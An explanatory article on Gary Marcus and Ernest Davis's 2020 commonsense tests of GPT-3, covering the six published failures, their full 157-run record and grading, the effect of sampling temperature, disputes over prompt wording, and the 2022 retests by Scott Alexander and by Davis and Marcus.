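# Marcus and Davis's GPT-3 commonsense tests: the grape juice, dining table and bathing suit examples

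## The August 2020 article and its six examples

In August 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published six short texts that GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind, had continued in absurd ways. In the best known, a person drinks a glass of cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it and dies. Marcus and Davis took the six failures as evidence that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but nothing about what they refer to. The examples soon became part of a wider argument about whether any system built the same way could do better just by being larger.

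OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. A language model is a program that learns from a large stock of existing writing to assign probabilities to possible next pieces of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, ten times as many as any earlier model of the same general design. It was what people now call a base model, which means OpenAI had trained it to predict the next piece of text but had not trained it further to follow instructions or answer questions.

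The prompt is the text a person types in, and the completion is the text the model adds. When OpenAI (2020) announced a commercial service built on GPT-3 that June, it explained that the system would return a completion "attempting to match the pattern you gave it". If the prompt is the opening of a story, the model continues the story. It produces the completion piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each choice. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next piece, so the same prompt should give the same completion. At higher temperatures, a second run may give a completely different one.

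Marcus is a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who was running a robotics company, Robust.AI, in 2020. Davis is a professor of computer science at the same university and wrote a book on representing commonsense knowledge in a form computers can use. In this field, commonsense reasoning means drawing the everyday conclusions about objects, bodies and people that nearly every adult draws without effort. Marcus and Davis had written *Rebooting AI* together in 2019, and Marcus had already made the same complaint about GPT-2 that they made about GPT-3.

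That earlier complaint appeared in January 2020 in The Gradient, an online magazine, as *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned from 40 gigabytes of text, with nothing built in about grammar, space, time or objects, so Marcus treated it as an experiment on an old philosophical question. Empiricists in the line of John Locke hold that experience is more or less enough to produce a mind, while nativists, including Marcus, hold that minds need innate starting points. Marcus gave GPT-2 credit for fluent, mostly grammatical prose that kept to its topic, and for completing a sentence about growing up in Athens with a claim to speak fluent Greek. Its failures included completions in which two trophies on a table plus one more made five, four plates with one cookie on each made 24 cookies, and someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English.

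Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told *The New Yorker* that a machine that could predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus answered that "prediction does not equal understanding". Readers of the trophy sentence keep track of what is on the table, but a system can learn that the sentence ends with a number without doing so. In the Gradient essay, Marcus concluded that the experiment in Locke's hypothesis had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, appeared four months later.

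Marcus and Davis could not run GPT-3 themselves. OpenAI had opened it as a private beta, with a programme for academics that took very few researchers and had tens of thousands of applicants by the time the company updated its announcement in September. In Marcus and Davis (2020), *GPT-3, Bloviator*, the *MIT Technology Review* article that included the six examples, they complained that OpenAI had "put us off indefinitely" while letting journalists in, and called this a serious breach of scientific ethics. (A bloviator is someone who talks at length and says little.) In their notes on the experiments, they described OpenAI's response as a refusal, though it seems to have been a friendly postponement. Marcus recalled in 2022, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, that Greg Brockman, the company's chief technology officer, had promised an invitation with "special priority", and that it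 never came. OpenAI did not open general access until November 2021. In the meantime, Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who did have access, ran 157 tests for them, and they chose six to print.

### Grape juice, the table and the bathing suit

In the grape juice story, told in the second person, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and then absentmindedly add about a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay. You try sniffing it, but you have a bad cold and can't smell anything. The prompt almost certainly ends with "You are very thirsty. So you". GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead."

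Where the prompt ends determines how much of the story GPT-3 wrote. Marcus and Davis printed the completions in bold, which plain-text copies of the article lose, so a reader of such a copy can easily mistake the drinking for part of the prompt. Other runs make the boundary fairly clear. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, the full list of results that Marcus and Davis put online, includes two runs of the same story with bleach in place of grape juice. GPT-3's text begins with "drink it" in one and "take a big gulp" in the other. When they reran the grape juice prompt two years later, in Davis and Marcus (2022), *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, the new text began at the same place, with "decide to give it a try". So GPT-3 wrote both the drinking and the death. It also wrote a closing moral, which the magazine version leaves out, advising anyone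 about to drink something to "make sure you know what it is".

Marcus and Davis objected that GPT-3 "seems to assume that grape juice is a poison", although the web is full of cranberry-grape recipes and Ocean Spray sells a drink called Cran-Grape. GPT-3's completion includes a death but gives no cause, and it never calls grape juice a poison, though retellings often attribute that claim to GPT-3. In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes Marcus as noting that the question made grape juice sound rather like a poison, so GPT-3 took it for one. The published comment contains no such concession about the wording of the prompt.

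In the second example, you are having a small dinner party and want to eat in the living room, but the table is in the dining room and is too wide for the doorway. The prompt ends with "you will have to", leaving GPT-3 to supply a way of getting the table through. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, prints the prompt and completion separately and puts the break in the same place. GPT-3 answered "remove the door" and continued, "You have a table saw, so you cut the door in half and remove ..."

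Marcus and Davis called this "one confusion after another" and explained each confusion in turn. Most people would tip the table on its side or take its legs off. Removing a door does sometimes help, but rarely, and hardly anyone would do it for a dinner party. Someone who did would lift the door off its hinges, since sawing it doesn't help and sawing off only the top half is pointless. A table saw is also built into a work table, so it could not cut a door that is still standing. By their account, "remove the door" is a poor answer but not an impossible one, and the completion stops making sense only at the saw. Some people who retell the story mistakenly say that GPT-3 sawed the table in half rather than the door. Sawing the table would have made it possible to get it through the doorway.

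In the third example you are a defense lawyer due in court. While dressing you find a bad stain on the pants of your suit. "However, your bathing suit is clean and very stylish"; it is, in fact, expensive French couture, a birthday present from Isabel. The prompt closes with "You decide that you should wear", and GPT-3 added "the bathing suit to court". In the next sentence you arrive at the courthouse, where a bailiff meets you and escorts you to the courtroom. (The second run of the same prompt also chose the bathing suit, in slightly different words, which is how one can tell that the choice was GPT-3's.)

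Marcus and Davis suggested that the word "However", followed by the mention of a clean bathing suit, had led GPT-3 to treat swimwear as a possible substitute for a suit. They objected that no real lawyer would consider it, that the bailiff would probably refuse entry, and that a judge might well find the lawyer in contempt. The bailiff's calm in the completion is more telling than the lawyer's choice of clothes, because a writer who put a lawyer in a bathing suit for a joke would have somebody in the story notice. The online notes include a qualification that the magazine version lacks, saying that no lawyer would consider it "except as a fantasy". The exception is significant because GPT-3 was designed only to continue whatever kind of text it received, and nothing in the prompt marks it as a question about real courtrooms.

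A piece in the *Hindustan Times* wrongly credited the tests to MIT. MIT owns the magazine that published them, but Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts and Summers-Stay ran them.

### The other three examples

The dry cleaner example is the only one of the six that contains a direct question. The speaker dropped some clothes off at the dry cleaner's yesterday, has yet to pick them up, and asks, "Where are my clothes?" GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." Marcus and Davis read this as evading the question and failing to keep track of where objects are. Marcus had already reported that GPT-2 had the same trouble with this question.

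Marcus and Davis took the example of the present for Jack from Charniak (1972), *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*, an MIT doctoral thesis. Charniak asked how a person answers questions about children's stories, and proposed a program that would do so by relating each story to background knowledge of the real world. In the example, Janet and Penny are shopping for presents, and Janet says she will buy Jack a top, the spinning toy. Penny tells her not to, and the prompt ends with her words "He has a top. He will". Marcus and Davis wanted the continuation "make you take it back". The passage doesn't mention returning goods to a shop, so a reader has to know that a child with one top has little use for another, and that an unwanted present can go back. GPT-3 wrote that Jack "will get a top", and then had Janet say again that she would get Jack one.

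Marcus and Davis rewrote this prompt because they thought the ending of their first version might be unfairly hard to continue. In that version, "you" went shopping with Penny, and the text broke off at "He will make you." The magazine at first printed the example with the wrong pair of speakers and later ran a correction. Marcus and Davis wrote that nearly fifty years after Charniak's work, the problem remained beyond the reach of AI language technology.

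In the last and strangest example, someone at a party adds sugar to a glass of sour lemonade and, finding no spoon, stirs it with a cigarette. The prompt ends with "turned out to be a bad idea because", and GPT-3 continues, "it kept falling on the floor." Then, with no transition, an unidentified "he" decides to start the Cremation Association of North America, now "a major cremation provider with 145 locations".

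The lemonade completion is also the only one of the six generated with random sampling. The other five used temperature 0, while this one used Summers-Stay's preferred settings: a temperature of 0.7; a top_p of 0.9, which limits each choice to the most likely candidates that together hold 90 percent of the probability; and a frequency penalty of 0.5, which makes the model less likely to repeat words it has already used. GPT-3 could have produced many other completions at those settings, so the one about crematoria shows how far it could stray from the topic within two sentences, but not how often it did.

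### From six failures to a claim about language models

Marcus and Davis built a general argument on these completions, and its parts have different kinds of support. They began by reporting serious problems "in every domain of reasoning and comprehension that we tested": biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and simple coherence. This is a modest observation, because a single failure in each domain is enough to make it true, however many other questions in that domain GPT-3 got right.

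Marcus and Davis went on to claim that GPT-2 had "suffered from exactly the same weaknesses". They had a direct comparison only for the dry cleaner question. In the other cases, the two models had made broadly similar kinds of mistakes. GPT-2 had made mistakes about causes, quantities and medical matters, and GPT-3 made mistakes about drinks and doorways. This similarity doesn't show whether the mistakes had become rarer. In January Marcus had put GPT-2's accuracy on his own pilot benchmark at about 20.6 percent, but the August article gives no corresponding figure for GPT-3. Their statement that the extra scale "has helped, but only a bit" was a judgment, probably an honest one, that they didn't support with a measurement.

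They also misdescribed the scale when they wrote that GPT-3 had "a hundred times more input data" than its predecessor. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts GPT-3's training text at 570 gigabytes, about fourteen times GPT-2's 40, and Marcus and Davis themselves give 450 gigabytes elsewhere in the article. The number of parameters, not the amount of data, had grown more than a hundredfold. The error doesn't affect the examples, but it matters to an argument about what more data can and can't achieve, because the data had grown far less than Marcus and Davis supposed.

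Marcus and Davis's argument centres on why the failures occur. They wrote that systems like GPT-3 learn about text and how people use words in relation to other words, not about the world. They described what such a system does as "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting", stitching together variations on text it has seen. In the grape juice example, they argued that GPT-3 produced "You are now dead" because that phrase or something like it often follows sentences about being unable to smell, being very thirsty and drinking. They argued that a genuinely intelligent agent would instead consider whether the two juices are safe to mix.

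All of this is inference. Marcus and Davis cited no passages from the training text in which such a death follows such a drink, and they could not look inside the model. Their notes contain some support that they left out of the magazine. At temperature 0, the same story with bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant in the glass ended each time in a hospital. Four very different additions, one of them harmless, all led to disaster, which suggests that the ominous build-up influenced the ending more than the ingredient did. If so, the comment printed under the example is wrong to say that the model assumed grape juice is a poison, because a model following the pattern of a cautionary tale has assumed nothing about grape juice. Marcus and Davis used both explanations, a false belief in the comment and an absence of beliefs in the argument, and the second fits their evidence better.

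Marcus and Davis's strongest claim in the article is that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". They say it never infers that grape juice is a drink, or that social norms keep bathing suits out of courthouses. The examples don't establish this. A bad completion shows that the model did not use a piece of knowledge on that prompt, but it may still have that knowledge and use it on other prompts. Marcus and Davis anticipated this objection, since they had got the right answer about the juice themselves by rewording the question. They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

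That answer is a good defence of a different claim, that people should not rely on GPT-3. If its mistakes are bad and nobody can predict them, it is an unsafe source of advice, however it works inside. Summers-Stay made this point to Marcus and Davis in an analogy they quoted with approval. He compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who stays in character whatever happens and who "has never left home but only read about the world in books". When such an actor doesn't know something, he wrote, "it will just fake it", and nobody should take medical advice from an actor playing a doctor. The analogy works well as a warning, but it is more favourable to GPT-3 than the theory Marcus and Davis were defending, because someone who has only read about the world may still know a good deal about it.

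Marcus and Davis end the article by predicting that more data will give "a better, more fluent approximation to language" but not "trustworthy intelligence". They had two models to go on, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the prediction follows only if their explanation is right. If a system of this design learns only word patterns, more text will refine those patterns without giving it an understanding of the world. In *The Next Decade in AI*, published that February, Marcus (2020) had already called for hybrid systems that combine learning with stored knowledge, explicit reasoning and "cognitive models". The field was then putting most of its effort into larger training sets and more computing power, and Marcus expected the resulting systems to keep making mistakes like those in the grape juice and dining table examples.

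## The full test record and the dispute over prompting

Marcus and Davis's full online results cover 157 runs of about 80 different prompts. Summers-Stay ran nearly all the prompts twice, once at temperature 0 and once at his own preferred settings. Marcus and Davis graded every completion themselves, marking reasonable continuations as successes, clearly unreasonable ones as failures, and those that were nearly right or only barely possible as "flawed". They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed completions. Readers of the magazine article were unlikely to guess this, because all six printed examples are failures and the only correct answer in the article is to a reworded version of the juice question.

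The even split doesn't mean that GPT-3 could handle about half of everyday situations, because Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be difficult for the language technology of the day. They then tried them on AI Dungeon, a public text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any prompt that got a reasonable answer, without keeping a record of it. (Many of the stories are about "you" because AI Dungeon works best in the second person.) The game was an imperfect stand-in for GPT-3, because its makers had trained their model further on adventure stories, and in August 2020 the first reply to a player's own prompt came from GPT-2. A prompt that failed in the game had therefore not necessarily failed on GPT-3, which may be why so many of the remaining prompts succeeded when Summers-Stay ran them on GPT-3 itself.

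Marcus and Davis acknowledged most of this in their notes but not in the magazine. They described the list as an account of "haphazard experiments", discouraged anyone from using it as a benchmark, and called its totals "essentially meaningless". They still presented the same totals alongside those from a rerun in 2022.

The grading was uneven too. In one story, four children are camping in a leaking tent when a bear appears. They scare it off, and the prompt asks what they still have to deal with. GPT-3 correctly answered the leak in all four runs of two slightly different versions, each time adding a vague remark about the story or the book. Marcus and Davis complained that the remark was meaningless in three of the runs, but graded one of those a success, one flawed and one a failure. Elsewhere they passed a completion in which a twelve-inch box is "too small" for an eight-inch plate,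 and failed one in which a diner without a spoon asks to share a neighbor's.

### The same prompts at two settings

The selection has little effect on one comparison, because Summers-Stay ran the same prompts at both settings. Marcus and Davis did not publish separate totals for the two settings, but their labels make it possible to count them. In the 75 pairs of runs, GPT-3 succeeded 45 times at temperature 0 and only 23 times at the Summers-Stay settings. Several of the extra failures start correctly and then go off topic. In one, a sack of potatoes is on top of the flour, and you move the potatoes and then discover that someone has stolen the butter. Some of the failures recorded as bad reasoning therefore result from randomness in the choice of words.

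The six published prompts came out as follows.

| Prompt | Temperature 0 | Summers-Stay settings |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice | Failure: you die (printed) | Failure: it tastes a little funny, and your brother's look makes you stop |
| Dining table | Failure: you remove the door and saw it in half (printed) | Success: you "take it apart" |
| Bathing suit | Failure: you wear it to court (printed) | Failure: you wear it as "your only other option" |
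| Dry cleaner | Failure: "I have a lot of clothes" (printed) | Not run |
| Present for Jack | Failure: he "will get a top" (printed) | Failure: he won't like it, and Janet threatens the top he has |
| Lemonade | Success: the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass | Failure: the cremation business (printed) |

Where the two runs differed, Marcus and Davis printed the failure. Their article gives no settings, so readers could not know that GPT-3 had also suggested taking the table apart, or that it had given the lemonade story a sensible ending. Marcus and Davis replaced their first wording of the story about a present for Jack because they thought it might be unfair. With that wording, GPT-3 continued "He will make you" with "feel bad if you give him a top" in the Summers-Stay run, and they graded it a success. GPT-3 failed the replacement version twice.

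The record also includes successes that are hard to attribute to a stock phrase. In one prompt, a hotel keeper gives you directions to a bridge and mentions in passing that if you reach Gloucester, the town with the huge stone Masonic lodge, you have gone too far. On the way, you get lost in thought, then look up to see a granite building with the sign "Order of the Masons: Lodge 575". In one continuation, GPT-3 wrote that you are in Gloucester and have gone too far. At the other settings, it had you turn around and head back. Marcus and Davis called the first continuation one of GPT-3's more impressive successes. A system that tracked only words could have linked "Masonic", "Gloucester" and "gone too far" because they stand close together in the directions, so the result isn't conclusive. But GPT-3 still had to pick out the right few words from a long speech full of other place names.

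Marcus and Davis were more cautious about successes than about failures. When GPT-3 wrote that a photograph showing both Gustav Klimt, who died in 1918, and Andy Warhol, who was born in 1928, "is a fake", they warned against inferring that it had compared the dates, and suggested systematic tests of similar problems. That good advice applies equally to the grape juice example, where they inferred from one bad ending what GPT-3 believed about the drink.

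### Four things in a glass of cranberry juice

The juice story is the closest test in the record to a controlled experiment, because Summers-Stay ran it with four different additions and left the rest of the wording almost unchanged. At temperature 0, Marcus and Davis graded the hospital endings for bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant as successes and the death after grape juice as a failure. Each grade is fair by itself, but together they are hard to defend. Since GPT-3 also wrote that a teaspoon of grape juice was fatal, the hospital endings are poor evidence that it had connected bleach with poisoning. A system that ended every story of this kind in disaster would have received the same three successes.

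At the Summers-Stay settings, the results are close to the reverse of what they should be. The drinker takes two big gulps of the bleach mixture and "It tastes OK." The first sip with lubricant is also OK, and the suntan lotion tastes funny in a way the drinker can't place. Only the grape juice makes the drinker ill, with severe sickness a few days later, in a run that accidentally left out the word "juice" after "cranberry". These are single random completions of a sentence or two, and the bleach's harmful effects might have appeared in the next paragraph, so Marcus and Davis graded those runs as flawed for an "error of omission". Even so, the outcome doesn't match the toxicity of the liquid at either setting.

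Marcus and Davis attribute this to GPT-3 not knowing what such liquids do to a person. The rival explanation, that GPT-3 was continuing a cautionary tale, rests on how the story is told. The drinker is absentminded, thirsty and unable to smell because of a cold, and the drink looks OK. These details all help explain how someone could swallow something dangerous without noticing, and hardly anyone would include them in a story about a harmless mixture of juices.

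The moral that the magazine cut, about making sure you know what you are drinking, supports this reading. Fables and safety leaflets end that way, which suggests GPT-3 was continuing that kind of text. But the moral is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-3 wrote it after the death, and a sudden death makes a moral more likely whatever led GPT-3 to write the death.

Both explanations can be true. The cautionary-tale explanation accounts for the run of disasters at temperature 0. Ignorance alone does not, because a system that knew nothing about these liquids would have no particular reason to send everyone to the hospital. But ignorance, or at least a failure to use what it knew, explains why GPT-3 wrote a disaster even when the drink was grape juice. A person asked to finish the same story might also feel the pull of the build-up, but would probably invent an allergy or a mislabelled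 bottle to explain the death.

GPT-3 did better on a similar task, a story about stirring lemonade. Summers-Stay ran the story with a cigarette, a cookie and a paper napkin as the stirrer. At temperature 0, the cigarette butt gets stuck in the glass, the cookie crumbles and makes the lemonade cloudy, and the napkin disintegrates. The outcome does depend on the object here. The associations may be only verbal, since text about cookies often mentions crumbling, but they are correct. One likely reason for the better results is that the lemonade prompt ends with "turned out to be a bad idea because", which calls for a fact about the object, while the juice prompt ends just as a thirsty person is about to act.

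### Whether a different wording would have worked

In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis describe a version of the juice story that asked GPT-3 directly whether the mixture was dangerous. The prompt begins by explaining that some actions have serious consequences while others are perfectly fine, and that the task is to say which mixtures are dangerous. The story follows, then two options, dangerous or safe, and the words "The correct answer is:". GPT-3 chose the "safe" option.

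With two options, a guess would be right half the time, and Marcus and Davis don't report asking the same question about bleach. The correct answer about grape juice would have meant nothing if GPT-3 had also called the bleach mixture safe, but calling it dangerous would have been evidence against their claim that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world. The two-option run is missing from the list of 157, although Marcus and Davis wrote that the list included all the tests they ran.

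Much smaller changes to a prompt could also affect the result. One prompt describes sixty potential jurors, of whom 38 are released, and ends with "resulting in a jury of". GPT-3 first continued it with a page number, a jury of twelve and a muddle of other figures. Marcus and Davis then found an extra space at the end of the prompt. Without it, GPT-3 correctly answered 22. They blamed the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a language model works with. It normally attaches a space to the front of the word that follows, so a prompt that ends in a space is unusual input for the model. GPT-3 could evidently do the subtraction, but the typing slip hid this, and the run with the extra space still counts as one of the 70 failures.

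People who had spent a lot of time with GPT-3 concluded from cases like this that failure on one prompt doesn't prove the model lacks an ability. Arram Sabeti (2020) wrote in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* that you can prove it knows how to do something but "you can't prove that it doesn't", because a slightly different prompt may get a much better result. A bad prompt, an unlucky random choice or a misleading hint about what kind of text is wanted can each lead to a wrong answer, but a correct answer to a hard question is unlikely to come about by accident. On this view, a critic who wants to show that GPT-3 lacks some piece of knowledge has to try many wordings and settings first. The bathing suit prompt would be easy to criticize, since it has about as many words on the French couture and the gift from Isabel as on the lawyer's problem, and a writer who gives that much detail usually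 means to use it.

The argument is sound for single failures, but if every failure is blamed on the prompt, no result could ever count against the model. Someone who keeps rewording a question until the right answer appears may also have supplied the answer or waited for a lucky guess. A fairer test would keep the wording fixed and change the facts, to see whether the answers change with them. The bleach and grape juice runs do this for one wording, and GPT-3 did badly, but nobody had done it for the multiple-choice version.

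In an informal retest in 2020, an AI Dungeon player put questions from Marcus's essay on GPT-2 to GPT-3, which played Stephen Hawking. The player's introduction said that the physicist answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. "Hawking" answered correctly that an anvil dropped on a foot will crush it, that drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle will kill you, and that if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, A is bigger than C. He also said that two plates with one cookie each made two cookies, but that three such plates made eight. GPT-3 then wrote the questioner's next line, which politely corrected Hawking and gave the right answer, three, so the system could produce the correct number even though it had just given the wrong one. Another player, however, reported needing twenty tries to get the right number of cookies for four plates with two cookies each.

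These results make sense if a model can have a piece of knowledge without using it reliably. The corrected cookie sum and the jury of 22 suggest that GPT-3 had some grasp of small-number arithmetic, and the twenty tries show how unreliable that grasp was. Marcus and Davis's reply to the rewording argument, that you can't know in advance which formulation will work, is about reliability. A hint of success is still some evidence that the model has the knowledge, though Marcus and Davis mocked the optimist for whom any such hint means "there must be a pony in here somewhere". But it doesn't help someone who needs the right answer the first time and doesn't already know it.

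Summers-Stay's comparison of GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character fits both sides of the dispute. Changing the prompt from a story to an exam, or from a nameless narrator to Stephen Hawking, gives the actor a different scene, and in some scenes the character is supposed to be right. But the person writing the scene still can't tell from the performance alone which lines the actor knows and which he is making up.

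### Letting GPT-3 reject a question

If GPT-3 made up answers because the prompt seemed to require them, a prompt that allowed it to decline might prevent this. The idea came from a test by Kevin Lacker, who found that GPT-3 would answer nonsense questions, saying for example that the sun has one eye. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI added an introduction, with two examples, describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then began to reject nonsense questions.

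Sabeti tried this more thoroughly, at temperature 0 and with more examples. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected were unanswerable in practice, such as what Larry Page's email password is. Its answers to the questions it accepted were not always sensible; one was that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox. It also rejected ordinary questions that resembled the nonsense in the prompt. With an example about jumping by rainbow from Hawaii to seventeen in the prompt, it rejected a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows.

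Sabeti could also see how close each choice was, because OpenAI's interface displayed the probabilities of the possible next pieces of text. In one run of Cammarata's prompt, the start of "yo be real" had a probability of about 36 percent, and the next most likely option had about 18 percent. Marcus and Davis's record has no such figures, so readers can't tell whether "You are now dead" was much more likely than a harmless ending or only slightly more likely.

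The dispute over prompting resumed in June 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used GPT-3's answers to absurd questions as evidence of its emptiness. A user of the forum LessWrong replied, in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, that GPT-3 could often spot such questions if told to expect them. One commenter objected that the warning itself accounts for much of this success. Nonsense questions are rare, so a model might start by giving any question a one in 10,000 chance of being nonsense, and the warning might raise that to one in three. To become 80 percent sure that a question is nonsense, the model would need evidence about 40,000 times likelier to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one without the warning, but only eight times likelier with it. A simple clue, such as two words that seldom occur together, could meet the lower requirement. The starting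 figures are guesses, but the point also applies to the multiple-choice juice question, where GPT-3 is told beforehand that some of the mixtures are perfectly fine.

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating familiar questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. To test this, he wrote a prompt with three possible responses: the answer, "I don't know" for a meaningful question it couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for pure nonsense. He gave an example of each, used a later version of GPT-3 than Summers-Stay had, and published every question he ran. GPT-3 rejected as nonsense the questions of whether there are as many muses as planets and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It responded "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Of the seven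 questions it answered, it got five right. Davis concluded from this very small sample that GPT-3 was probably better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart, but "certainly not reliable". The option to decline had reduced the bluffing, but GPT-3 now responded "I don't know" to questions that almost any adult could work out.

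## The June 2022 retests and the argument over scaling

The six examples came back into dispute in June 2022 because of a bet about AI image generation. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had noticed that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E made silly mistakes, and he guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of them. A reader called Vitor thought this was naive, and the two bet on it. To explain his confidence, Alexander took the prompts on which GPT-2 and GPT-3 had failed for Marcus and tried them on the newest GPT-3 he could get. He reported in *My Bet* that it scored 4.5 out of 6 on the examples from the magazine. Davis and Marcus responded by rerunning their whole 2020 list, so the six examples have two sets of new completions, each with its own marks.

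| Prompt | Alexander's run | His mark | Davis and Marcus's run | Their mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice | You take a sip to see if the grape juice has ruined the taste | Right | It won't taste great but "will probably be fine" | Flawed |
| Dining table | You take the legs off | Right | You turn it sideways | Success |
| Bathing suit | You wear it, though it is normally inappropriate | Half right | The same, with hot weather as a possible excuse | Failure |
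| Dry cleaner | "Your clothes are at the dry cleaner's" | Right | The same | Success |
| Present for Jack | He "will like a bottom" | Wrong | He will make you "buy him a top" | Failure |
| Lemonade | The ash makes it more bitter, so you pour it out | Right | Ashes get into the lemonade | Success |

No completion in either set has someone die from drinking grape juice or saw a door in half. But two of the four completions that Alexander gave full marks are weak evidence of progress, because the original GPT-3 had already produced completions in which the table is taken apart and the lemonade story ends sensibly, in the runs that Marcus and Davis left out of the magazine. Rerunning the old model might have fixed those two. The grape juice result is better evidence, because the old model had failed that story at both settings.

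In the example about a present for Jack, Davis and Marcus also seem to have marked the wrong prompt as Alexander's. The one they marked is apparently the early wording, ending "He will make you", which they had dropped in 2020 as possibly unfair. The next prompt on their list ends at "He will", as Alexander's did. GPT-3 continued that prompt with "like a book", which they graded a success.

The two lawyer completions are almost the same. In both, the lawyer decides to wear the bathing suit, and the story then turns into advice that swimwear is normally wrong for court, with suggestions for excusing it. Alexander, who was grading the text as a continuation of a story, gave half credit because GPT-3 had followed the story's direction and recognized a bad idea. He withheld the rest because the text suggested that the court might forgive the lawyer. Davis and Marcus, who were grading its statements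 about courtrooms, failed their version. They pointed out that theirs, unlike Alexander's, included the "wholly implausible" idea that a court would allow bathing suits in hot weather.

Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 never infers that social norms keep bathing suits out of courthouses. The new completions contradict this, at least for the newer model. It chose the bathing suit and then stated the norm in its next sentence, so it had the information but did not use it when choosing the clothes.

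### The GPT-2 questions and the Trenton defence

Alexander also retried nine prompts from Marcus's January 2020 essay on GPT-2 and judged that the newer model got between five and seven right. In the correct answers, two trophies and one more now made three, four plates with one cookie each held four cookies, drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle was fatal, a person who grew up in Mykonos spoke Greek, and one who grew up in Hamburg spoke German. In the two plainly wrong answers, keys left in a pub were in the speaker's purse, and a bottle that had lost all its water still held a third of a litre. Alexander was undecided about the other two, in which a foot would "tend to bleed" after an anvil fell on it and a speaker from Trenton, New Jersey, was fluent in Spanish.

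Alexander defended the Trenton answer. Most people who grow up in Trenton speak English, but Americans hardly ever tell each other, in English, that they speak it fluently, so someone who mentions being fluent in a language probably means a different one. GPT-3's continuation described the speaker as a proud Latina. When Alexander asked instead for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, GPT-3 answered English. The defence works because it explains the first answer and predicts a different answer to the second wording.

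His defence of the purse prompt is less convincing. He argued that "My keys are now" suggests the keys have moved, which is reasonable. But his first rewording produced the answer that the keys would be "gone", and only the second, written as a question and answer, produced the answer that they were on the table in the bar. As with the rewordings of 2020, success on a later try is weak evidence of reliability. The water bottle prompt is also badly framed, since it asks roughly how much water is left after all of it has come out, but the answer of a third of a litre still contradicts the prompt. Alexander's general claim that GPT-3's clear errors were "usually because the question was phrased poorly" therefore rests mainly on two prompts.

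### Eighty prompts instead of six

Davis and Marcus ran 80 prompts once each on text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 then open to the public, at a temperature of 0.7. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed completions. The success rate was 50 percent, up from 45 percent in 2020, which they called "only a slight improvement". They acknowledged that the newer model was much less likely to give ridiculous answers or go off topic, and that its errors were subtler.

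Alexander retried only prompts that GPT-3 had failed, so his test could not show the newer model doing worse. Davis and Marcus used a larger set and found prompts on which it did. In one, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but text-davinci-002 answered five. The newer model also made a mistake on the story about directions to a bridge, which had produced one of the more impressive successes of 2020. Its completion correctly places you in Gloucester, the town that means you have gone too far, but then advises you to keep going north.

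The overall comparison is much less informative than these individual cases. The standard error of a difference between two success rates is a rough measure of how far chance alone would typically move it. For 71 successes in 157 runs and 40 in 80, it is

√(0.452 × 0.548 / 157 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 80) = √(0.00158 + 0.00313) ≈ 0.069,

or 6.9 percentage points. The observed gain is 4.8 points, about 0.7 of a standard error. A gap of that size could easily arise with no improvement at all, and it is equally compatible with a gain of ten or fifteen points. (The formula treats every run as independent, which these were not, so the figure is only approximate.)

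The two rates also come from different kinds of runs. The 2020 figure combines runs at temperature 0 with runs at the Summers-Stay settings, while the 2022 figure comes entirely from runs at temperature 0.7. In the 75 pairs of runs from 2020, GPT-3 succeeded 60 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 31 percent at the Summers-Stay settings, which also used a temperature of 0.7. The newer model's 50 percent is 19 points above the 31 percent, or about two and a half standard errors, but 10 points below the 60 percent. The comparison at 0.7 is fairer, though not exact, because Summers-Stay also limited the candidates for each choice and penalized repetition. It suggests that Davis and Marcus's headline figures understate the improvement, and that much of the improvement was in staying on track when words were chosen partly at random.

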